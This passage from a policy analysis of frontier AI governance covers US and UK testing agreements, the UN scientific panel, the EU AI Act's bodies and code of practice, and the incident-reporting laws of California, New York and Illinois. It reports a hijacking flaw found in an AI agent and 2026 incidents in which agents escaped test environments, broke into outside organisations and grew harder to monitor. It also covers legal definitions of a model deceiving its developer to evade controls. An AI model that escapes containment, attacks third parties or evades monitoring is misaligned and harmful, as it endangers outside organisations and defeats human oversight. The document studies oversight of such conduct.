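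The companies' promise at Bletchley did not immediately give the British institute access to their models. Politico reported in April 2024 that Google DeepMind was the only major developer to have given it anything like pre-release access. In August 2024 the US institute signed memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes the memoranda as a framework for the institute to receive major new models before and after release. Jackson (2024) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that they were not legally binding.

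In a typical test under such an agreement, the developer gives the institute access to a model close to release. Government specialists question it about biology or chemistry, set it hacking and programming tasks, and try to get past its safeguards. They send their findings to the developer, who decides whether to fix anything and when to release the model. In late 2024 the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in this way. They published the results after release and cautioned that they had limited time for testing.

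This arrangement can give testers a good deal of access. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that developers frequently hand over models with their safeguards reduced or removed, so evaluators can see what a model could do for someone who got around its protections. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, and specialists from other agencies can take part. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

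In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two security flaws in its ChatGPT Agent. An attacker who combined them with a method for hijacking the agent could have taken control of a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated the two agreements from 2024 to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk reported. It then had agreements with five developers. Meta was the only major US developer without one, according to *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026). In June Meta said it hoped to sign soon (Hale, 2026, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*). By August it had at least accepted a separate White House framework for voluntary review of frontier models.

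Britain has signed broader memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind that include work with its institute. Companies still take part voluntarily, and the institute does not certify any model as safe. If a model's weights can be downloaded, an institute can test it without an agreement, as CAISI did in 2025 with models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

NIST announced the 2026 agreements without stating what CAISI may publish. In June 2026 the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on leading models' capabilities, according to Hsiao's *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (2026). Members of Congress began asking for an explanation in August. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the center was still not publishing its research as of November.

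Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed account of how a model helps with a bioweapon could be dangerous. But the administration has also withheld the rules. Fortune (2026) reported that the administration did not plan to publish the August framework, so outsiders did not know which models it covered or which "trusted partners" would get early access. After a freedom-of-information lawsuit, the administration reached an agreement in September with a nonprofit, the Protect Democracy Project, but then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

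The center is also small and unsettled. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. In April 2026 its director lost the job within days of being hired, and the next one resigned after a few months. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. Some critics fear this will let politics influence the center's findings. Others think being closer to the president could bring it more attention and money.

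The British institute has published more about its work, including the *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, which drew on tests of more than 30 models. American customers may therefore learn more about an American company's models from the British government than from the US government.

### Cooperation between countries

In November 2024 the United States hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its initial members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The members agreed to work on common test methods, and ran joint tests of how well models behave in different languages and as autonomous agents. In December 2025 they renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the United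 Kingdom as coordinator. The network cannot require a developer to hand over a model.

The United Nations includes China but has less direct access to AI models. In August 2025 the General Assembly passed a resolution creating the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Both deal only with non-military AI.

The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General proposes them after an open call for candidates, and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff cannot serve. Experts from universities, companies and civil society can all apply, but the resolution reserves no seats for them. The General Assembly approved the first members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against.

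The panel's main job is to write an annual report that summarizes the evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and effects without recommending particular policies. It presents the report to the Global Dialogue, where governments and other stakeholders discuss cooperation. The resolution scheduled the first Dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. The co-chairs summarize each discussion, but participants do not adopt binding rules. By Ansell and Gash's definition, the Dialogue is closer to consultation than to collaborative governance.

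Researchers disagree about whether the UN should have a larger role. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) argues for a system centered on the UN, because national rules cannot contain risks that cross borders and existing efforts are fragmented. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) argues that centralization is premature and favors many overlapping networks, which can adapt faster and keep working when one part fails.

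The events of 2026 give some support to the second view. When CAISI stopped publishing, the British institute could continue, whereas a single world institute might have stopped if its most powerful member objected. But overlapping networks help little with a developer that belongs to none of them. Kerry and colleagues themselves expect only limited cooperation between the United States and China in bodies such as the UN.

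### Testing the case for voluntary cooperation

Supporters of voluntary arrangements argue that they are quick to set up, which has been true at least of the signing. The White House commitments took weeks to negotiate, and OpenAI's repair shows that a private warning can lead to a fix in a day. Following through took longer, and nearly three years after Bletchley the US government was still asking Meta to sign a testing agreement.

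Flexibility is another advantage. Companies can try different approaches and aim for something other than minimizing their legal risk, as Wang and colleagues note. The institutes can rewrite an agreement when models change, without asking a legislature. The same freedom allowed companies to weaken their safety frameworks and the US government to stop releasing results. A change in government policy can do as much damage as companies leaving at will, which is the focus of most criticism of voluntary pledges.

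Candor is probably the strongest argument for an agency that can't penalize developers. Developers have given CAISI unreleased models with the safeguards removed, and might share less with an agency that could fine them for what it found. However, outsiders can't tell what developers held back, and aviation reporting suggests that people can be candid even when a regulator has the power to punish.

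Better wording cannot solve the problem of companies that don't sign a pledge. The least cautious developer has the least reason to sign, and its rivals must then decide whether to keep promises it never made. Other weaknesses are easier to fix without a statute. Wang and colleagues recommend precise commitments, tailored to what each company does, with a public progress report after six months. The six companies that signed a White House accord in September 2026 agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

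## The EU AI Act's shared institutions, from 2024

The European Union's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, makes legally binding much of what companies had only promised in Seoul. Most of the Act covers particular uses of AI, such as hiring or medical devices, but one chapter covers general-purpose models. The chapter's strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which is roughly the Act's term for frontier models. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The provider, meaning the company that develops such a model and puts it on the EU market, must test it, assess and reduce severe risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents.

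These duties began on 2 August 2025, but nobody could enforce them until a year later. The Act also names four bodies to share the work of applying its rules.

### The four bodies

| Body | Members | Who chooses them | What it can do | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office (Article 64) | Commission staff | The European Commission, the EU's executive | Investigate providers and enforce the rules on general-purpose models | Enforcing since August |
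| AI Board (Articles 65 and 66) | One representative per member state | Each government | Advise the Commission and coordinate national authorities | Held its tenth meeting in November |
| Advisory forum (Article 67) | Companies, civil society groups, academics, some EU agencies and standards bodies | The Commission | Give opinions and recommendations | First met in June, elected co-chairs in November |
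| Scientific panel (Article 68) | 60 independent experts | The Commission | Advise the AI Office and warn it about risks | Members appointed in June, second regular meeting in November |

Of the four, only the AI Office can compel a company to act, and it does so in the Commission's name. Critics often say that it is too small. Before enforcement began, Agence Europe reported that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people in late July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

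Article 65 gives each member state one representative on the AI Board for a three-year term. The AI Office attends but has no vote. Ireland chaired the Board's meeting on 18 November 2026 because it held the EU's rotating presidency. The Board discussed tests of self-driving vehicles, AI literacy and prohibited practices, among other topics. It also endorsed rules for an elected chair with a two-year term, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

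Companies and civil society groups have seats on the advisory forum. The Act requires the Commission to balance commercial and non-commercial interests when it picks the members, and the forum has a co-chair for each side. In November its members elected Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights group, and Catarina Santos Nunes of Starkdata, a Portuguese analytics company. They also adopted rules of procedure and discussed possible topics for their advice, including AI companions and AI agents, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. The forum is therefore operating but has barely started its main job of giving advice.

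The scientific panel has moved faster. Its experts serve in a personal capacity and must be independent of AI providers. Its chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, co-wrote the proposal for a UN-centered system discussed earlier. By late November the panel had contributed questions to an inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic and begun planning work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

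The forum and the panel both started late. The Commission appointed the panel's experts 22 months after the Act entered into force, and the forum first met that month. By then, providers had been subject to the Act's duties for most of a year, with neither body in place to comment on how the Commission was applying them.

By Ansell and Gash's definition, most of this is consultation. Companies and civil society have guaranteed seats on the forum, but the Commission chooses who fills them and can ignore the forum's advice. The arrangement at least makes it clear who is responsible for a decision.

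### From a warning to a fine

The panel has one power that the forum lacks, which is to issue a formal warning called a qualified alert. A warning that led all the way to a penalty would go through these steps:

1. **The panel votes.** *Article 90* allows an alert if the panel has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the conditions for a model with systemic risk. Article 18 of the implementing regulation requires a simple majority of the panel's members, which means 31 votes if all 60 seats are filled.
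2. **It sends the AI Office its reasons.** The alert must describe the facts and give a contact point at the provider.
3. **The AI Office informs the AI Board and decides whether to act.** The Act says that the Commission "may" use its powers after an alert, so it can also decline.
4. **The AI Office asks the provider for documents and information.** It can hold a structured dialogue with the company first.
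5. **The AI Office evaluates the model.** It can do so if the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, and appoint outside experts to run the tests, among them members of the panel.
6. **The Commission orders measures.** It can require the provider to comply with the Act or reduce a risk. It can also require the company to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it.
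7. **The Commission imposes a fine.** The company has a right to be heard first and can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

The Commission can also start at the fourth step on its own initiative, as it has in every case made public so far. The Commission's account of the panel's work up to 25 November 2026 mentions no alert, so the panel had probably not issued one by then. But Article 90 does not require the Commission to announce alerts, so the panel could have issued one confidentially.

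A fine can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The 3% limit applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million. In the release game described earlier, if the chance of detection is one half, even the maximum fine deters only releases that would gain the company less than 1.5% of a year's turnover. For a fast-growing developer, a few weeks' lead over a rival could be worth more than that. An order to leave the European market is probably the more serious threat.

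A company can also be fined for obstructing the process. Elisabetta Righini, a lawyer at Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that refusing an information request, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation is "finable on its own". Otherwise, a company with something to hide could prefer a small penalty for silence to a large one for the underlying violation.

### How the code of practice was written

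The Act sets obligations for providers of general-purpose models but gives little detail on how to meet them. Article 56 leaves that detail to a code of practice drawn up with the AI Office's help, a form of co-regulation. The code was due by 2 May 2025. If no adequate code existed by that August, the Commission could write common rules itself, a power that wrote Ansell and Gash's "shadow of the state" into the law.

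Work started in September 2024 with an online meeting of nearly 1,000 participants, including providers, companies that build on their models, academics, copyright holders and civil society groups. They joined four working groups, which covered transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards, and governance inside companies. Thirteen independent experts chaired the groups and wrote the text. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who leads the *International AI Safety Report*, was one of them. Participants commented in writing and at meetings but did not vote on the result.

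The chairs published three drafts, in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final version on 10 July 2025, more than two months late. The early drafts had many gaps and open questions. The third was more specific and contained 16 commitments on safety and security, which the final version reduced to ten. The number of commitments matters less than their content, since a single commitment can contain several measures.

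The most contested change was to the list of risks that every signatory had to assess. Earlier drafts included large-scale discrimination, but the third draft moved it to a list of further risks for companies to consider, and civil society groups protested. The final code names four risks that signatories must always assess: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It also requires them to look for others, including risks to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. This partly addressed the critics' objection, though companies have more freedom to decide what they find under this general duty than when a risk is named.

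Commitment 8 of the code addresses the objection that shared responsibility leaves nobody accountable. It requires each signatory to define who inside the company oversees risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors the work, and who provides assurance that it is being done. The company must describe this division in its safety framework and give those people enough staff, money, information and computing power, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). Most voluntary frameworks written after Seoul were vague about at least some of this.

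### Who signed, and what they gained

By August 2025 more than two dozen companies had signed the code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No Chinese developer was among the first signatories. The Star's *EU transparency rules for general-purpose AI take effect* (2025) reported that Google, when announcing that it would sign, warned that the EU's rules could stifle innovation.

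Signing the code is voluntary, but providers must meet the Act's duties either way. A signatory can rely on the code to show that it complies with the Act, whereas a company that doesn't sign must prove its own methods are adequate. The Commission says it will focus on whether signatories keep to the code, which should mean fewer requests for information, and it can take their commitments into account when setting a fine. In the first year the AI Office also promised to work closely with providers, "in particular those who adhere" to the code, as EUbusiness put it.

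These advantages appeal to companies that want predictable treatment, but much less to those that doubt the Commission will enforce the Act at all.

### The complaint about privileged access

In April 2025 the lobbying watchdogs Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl accused the Commission of giving large developers a structural advantage in writing the code. They drew on lobbying documents and interviews with participants. Providers had their own workshops with the chairs. Other participants mostly joined large online meetings, where they could submit questions through an app and support other people's questions with emoji. The groups argued that the companies' greater access had helped them weaken the text.

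The Commission announced the separate workshops for providers when it launched the process. It explained that the code was mainly addressed to providers, promised to share minutes with all participants, and pointed to the independence of the chairs. Separate workshops had some justification, since only the providers could explain whether a proposed test was feasible on an unreleased model. But minutes are a poor substitute for attending, because a civil society group that reads a company's argument afterwards cannot answer it when the chairs first hear it.

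The evidence for unequal access is strong, but the evidence that it changed particular clauses of the code is mostly circumstantial. The chairs moved discrimination off the mandatory list, which is consistent with the complaint, but they could have done so for other reasons. Meta's refusal to sign suggests that companies did not get everything they wanted. The design also fits Ansell and Gash's warning that weaker participants need deliberate support, which an emoji vote does not provide.

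### Reporting serious incidents

Providers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Commission has published a template for these reports and states that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. A company that files a report gets much less protection than an American pilot who does, because the AI Office can investigate the company.

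The Act's definition of a serious incident depends on harm. As DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, sets out, an AI system's malfunction must lead, directly or indirectly, to one of these results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

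Companies have complained that many of these terms are vague. For AI threats, a more basic problem is that the definition excludes near-misses. A regulator may learn more about the next disaster from an agent that breaks out of a test and is caught before it does damage than from a minor accident, but the agent's developer can argue that there is nothing to report.

The code of practice partly fills this gap, but only for companies that have signed it. The deadline for a signatory's first report depends on the harm. It is two days if critical infrastructure suffers a serious disruption, five after a major breach of cybersecurity, ten if somebody dies and 15 for other serious harm. California allows 15 days for most incidents. The five-day category covers breaches connected with the model, including the theft of its weights, even if nobody is hurt.

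OpenAI's reports show how much depends on a company's own interpretation of what it must report. OpenAI notified the AI Office after its models broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, in July 2026. It did not formally report an incident in May in which its agents used RubyGems, a public software registry, or another in which its models turned a German website into an improvised discussion forum. Independent security researchers revealed the RubyGems incident in September and alleged that the agents had looked for ways to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said the agents had performed harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the allegation.

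Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026) suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting "serious" fairly narrowly, and notes that the Act is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be. Without knowing what the agents did, it is too strong to call the missing RubyGems report a plain breach of the Act, as some coverage did. But without a report, the regulator has one less way to find out what they did. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

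### Amendments and the start of enforcement

The EU amended the Act shortly before enforcement began, through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which became law in July 2026. It postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as recruitment, to 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk AI inside regulated products to 2 August 2028. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, the regulation also bans AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material, from 2 December 2026.

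The postponement also affects incident reporting. Providers of high-risk systems have a separate duty to report incidents, with strict deadlines that start once the provider sees at least a reasonable likelihood that its system caused the incident. Taylor Wessing (2025), a law firm, notes that providers can send an incomplete report first and finish it later. This duty presumably applies to little until the high-risk rules take effect. For now, the AI Office will hear about incidents mainly from companies that make the models, and much less from those that sell recruitment software or medical devices built on them.

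The delay did not change the rules for general-purpose models, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. This exception matters less as developers replace old models.

The new powers help the Commission most when a company hesitates to give access to a model. Before August, the EU had sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months, and Anthropic agreed to share it only in June. The Commission can now demand access and fine a company that refuses, while the British and American test institutes still rely on companies to agree.

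The European Commission calls its technical compliance dialogues with providers a "first tool of choice" and says it will use its formal powers where the dialogues are not sufficient. Starting with dialogue is sensible when a company is cooperative, because engineers are more likely to explain a problem in a technical discussion than in a legal reply. But outsiders learn little about what the two sides discuss or how long a problem has gone unresolved.

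The AI Office has also opened a complaint tool for individuals and businesses, a secure channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build on a provider's model, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The last channel could be especially useful because these companies often see failures first and otherwise depend on the provider to report them.

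Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* reported that the EU sent the first formal requests for information to more than 30 providers. They covered security, independent testing and how companies monitor their models after release. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, called a parallel request for missing summaries of training data "a necessary first step" but not enough to enforce the Act.

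### The agent incidents as a test

The first hard case arose before the powers took effect. During tests in the summer of 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic reached the internet and broke into outside organizations. Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the Commission was in talks with both companies by 31 July. Constantin (2026), citing Euronews, reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the companies handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests.

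The Commission asked about every case in which a model had escaped its test environment. It asked whether the EU had been affected and how the companies had changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. The scientific panel helped write these questions instead of issuing an alert, which was probably the better use of its time because the AI Office already knew about the case.

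Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Even if an investigation opens in December, about five months will have passed since OpenAI's disclosure. The Act's procedure is therefore of little use for stopping an incident in progress, though it could still change how companies run their tests.

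The main legal question is whether the Act covers those tests. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on a model before a company places it on the market or puts it into service. Some lawyers argue that this puts internal tests outside the Commission's authority. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, says in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment when a product enters the market. He sees no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply before then.

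The Commission takes a broader view. It told Soares that providers must assess and reduce systemic risks throughout a model's life, "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". This view is more convincing for a model that reaches the market, because its provider then has to answer for the earlier stages as well, than for a research model that the company never releases. Alternatively, the people who spoke to Bloomberg suggested treating the incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research.

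A third argument is that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and an agent that hacks a real company has left the laboratory. But the Act defines real-world testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose, to gather data, and an accidental escape does not fit that definition well. Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, argues that a developer's internal use of a system can count as putting it into service. This would help with agents that do the developer's everyday work, but a test is not obviously such a use.

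The outcome may depend on which models escaped. If they were versions of models already on sale in Europe, the companies had continuing duties for them and the exemption looks weak. If they were unreleased prototypes, the Commission would have a harder case under the Act. Both companies also signed the code, promising to reassess risks after serious incidents and add safeguards when a risk is no longer acceptable. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggests checking whether they kept those promises.

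Even if the Commission won that argument, its remedies would be awkward to apply. It can order a company to withdraw a model from the market, but a model under test is not on the market. Pandit points out that a provider can also say it has shut down the model and moved on to another. He suggests that regulators could instead restrict models' access to the internet until the company has fixed the safety problem. The Commission might be able to base such an order on its power to require risk reduction, but it has not yet tried to do so.

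The Commission would also need the staff and political support to see an investigation through. President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion under a different law in July 2026. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, believes the AI Office has the powers it needs but lacks the backing, money and expertise to use them quickly. Three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, pointed out in an open letter to EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check those declarations, including how much computing power a company used and what its own tests found.

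## US state laws on frontier AI, 2024 to 2026

While the EU was writing its code of practice, the United States had no federal statute on the safety of frontier models, and several states wrote their own laws. The first serious attempt, California's SB 1047 by State Senator Scott Wiener, failed. It would have covered models that cost at least $100 million to train and placed duties on their developers, on the data centers that rented them computing power, and on auditors. Developers would have needed a way to shut a model down completely.

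Yoshua Bengio supported California's SB 1047, but much of the industry fought it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Newsom argued that focusing only on the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller models might prove just as dangerous. This history comes from *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The law Newsom signed a year later also defines its models by computing power, so his objection largely applies to it too.

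### The working group's argument

After the veto, Newsom convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, whose June 2025 report proposed an approach it called "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, explains the reasoning. Acting early may lock in rules that do not work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious risks. A sensible first law therefore produces evidence. It lets companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own safety practices, but requires them to disclose what they do and gives others the means to check it.

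Bommasani and colleagues, who wrote the working group's report, recommended four tools, each of which provides evidence that the others miss:

- **Transparency** gives outside researchers something to study, because companies otherwise keep their research on risks to themselves.
- **Third-party assessment** lets independent experts test a model's safety and vulnerabilities, so that the public does not depend on the developer's own results.
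- **Whistleblower protection** helps to reveal problems that a company leaves out of its published documents.
- **Incident reporting** shows what happens once people are using a model, which tests before release can miss.

Three of these became duties in California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, while third-party assessment became optional. Wiener wrote this bill too, and the advocacy groups Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project sponsored it, according to the California Legislature's bill analysis (2025).

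### Three laws with a common text

New York's legislature passed a tougher bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. It would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). It also set fines of up to $10 million for a first offense and $30 million for later ones, according to *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, published by the privacy association IAPP. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, but only after the legislature agreed to change it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". In March 2026, Hochul signed a replacement that repealed the original text and closely followed California's law. Illinois then used much of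 the same wording in SB 315.

The table draws on the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final text signed | September 2025 | March 2026 | July 2026 |
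| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but safety frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the attorney general |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if there is imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
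| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

All three laws define a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count toward the total. The main duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

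A large developer must publish a safety framework that covers ten topics, including how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, how it protects unreleased weights and how it handles risks from models it uses only internally. With each new model, it must publish a transparency report that summarizes its risk assessments and explains how much outside evaluators were involved. A smaller frontier developer needs to publish only basic facts, such as the model's intended uses, but it must also report incidents and must not mislead the public about catastrophic risks.

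Each company decides what its framework contains. A California Assembly committee analysis observed that SB 53 sets no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. But a large developer must comply with its own framework or face a fine, which makes its voluntary promises legally binding. This makes vague promises safer for companies than precise ones. A company can also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. SB 53 would therefore not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its pledge in February 2026, though the company presumably had to justify the change.

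The fines are small for companies of this size. A developer with $500 million in revenue would pay at most 0.2% of it for a first violation, while the EU's ceiling is 3% or more. None of the three laws lets a state block a release on safety grounds. CSIS gives the example of Anthropic's Mythos. In April 2026, the company chose to offer it only to a limited group of vetted organizations because it was so good at finding security flaws, but no authority could have compelled the company to do so.

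### What counts as an incident

These laws define catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also contribute to the incident by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

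A company must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

1. Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Tests designed to provoke such deception do not count.

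Only the fourth category covers anything like a near-miss. If a thief copied a model's weights, the developer would not have to report it until somebody was hurt. The EU's code of practice requires its signatories to report such a theft within five days. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. As far as is known, they injured nobody, and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion. Unless the models also deceived OpenAI in the way the fourth category describes, the company probably had no duty to report the break-in to California.

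Developers in California have 15 days from discovering an incident to report it. In New York and Illinois, they have 72 hours from when they know enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, so they cannot wait for a full investigation. The report can be very short in all three states. It must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. California's SB 53 does not explicitly let the Office of Emergency Services demand more, while New York's office may write rules on what companies must share after an incident.

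The state laws explicitly cover risks from a developer's internal use of its models, while lawyers are still debating whether the EU's AI Act does. Large developers must send the state a summary of their assessments of these risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule. In California the company can set that other schedule itself, but in New York and Illinois the state agency has to agree to it.

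### Employees, the public and academics

California and Illinois prohibit developers from punishing or silencing employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the state's act. This protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees have to rely on the states' general whistleblower laws. Large developers must also set up an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to each person who uses it, and inform directors at least once a quarter.

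In California, if an employee shows that speaking up contributed to being punished, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have punished them anyway. A court can also stop the retaliation while the case continues and order the company to pay the employee's legal fees. New York removed whistleblower protections from the RAISE Act during the legislative process. CSIS calls this a missed opportunity because such protections are inexpensive and widely considered effective.

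Members of the public can also report incidents, but the agencies only have to review reports from developers. People harmed by a model cannot sue the developer under these laws. SB 53 also does not cover systems that governments use to score people for benefits or flag them for fraud (CalMatters, 2025).

New York's law exempts accredited colleges doing AI research. In all three states, a developer can let outsiders evaluate a model without triggering the duties that come with a release, but none of the laws gives researchers a right to such access.

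A different part of SB 53 creates the closest thing to a collaborative body, a 14-member consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research. Four seats go to universities and national laboratories, three to labor organizations, three to ethicists, consumer advocates and similar groups, and four to technical experts. California reserved no such seats for workers and civil society in judging the safety of frontier models. The consortium's members are unpaid, and this part of the law takes effect only if the legislature funds it.

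### Why only Illinois kept the audit

Early versions of New York's RAISE Act required outside checks, but lawmakers removed them in the face of what CSIS describes as fierce opposition. In California, lawmakers added an audit requirement to Wiener's bill in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. Companies mostly opposed such requirements, while researchers such as Bengio argued that developers should not "grade their own homework". Both governors also had leverage, since Newsom had already vetoed one bill and Hochul signed the RAISE Act only on condition that lawmakers rewrite it. Sponsors who wanted a law therefore had good reason to drop its most contested clause.

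In Illinois, the objections were mostly about how the audit would work. According to *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, by the local radio station Rewind 93.5, amendments addressed concerns from Senate Republicans, Anthropic, the advocacy group Secure AI and the state's emergency agency. The amendments clarified who may conduct the audit, what it must include and how auditors must protect confidential information. Lawmakers also delayed the audit requirement by a year and ruled out lawsuits by private citizens. The bill then passed almost unanimously. The release of Mythos that spring may have helped it pass, since it had led even the White House to consider government review of new models.

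The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier safety, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer must show the auditor all materials reasonably needed for the audit, without redactions, but may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no notes. The developer cannot make payment depend on the audit's result, and must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

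However, the developer chooses and pays the auditor, who may want to be hired again the following year. Illinois does not approve auditors in advance, whereas Virginia and Connecticut have enacted schemes for approving private verifiers in advance. The state receives a redacted report. The audit checks whether the company followed the law and its own framework, not whether the model is safe, so a company with a weak framework could pass every year.

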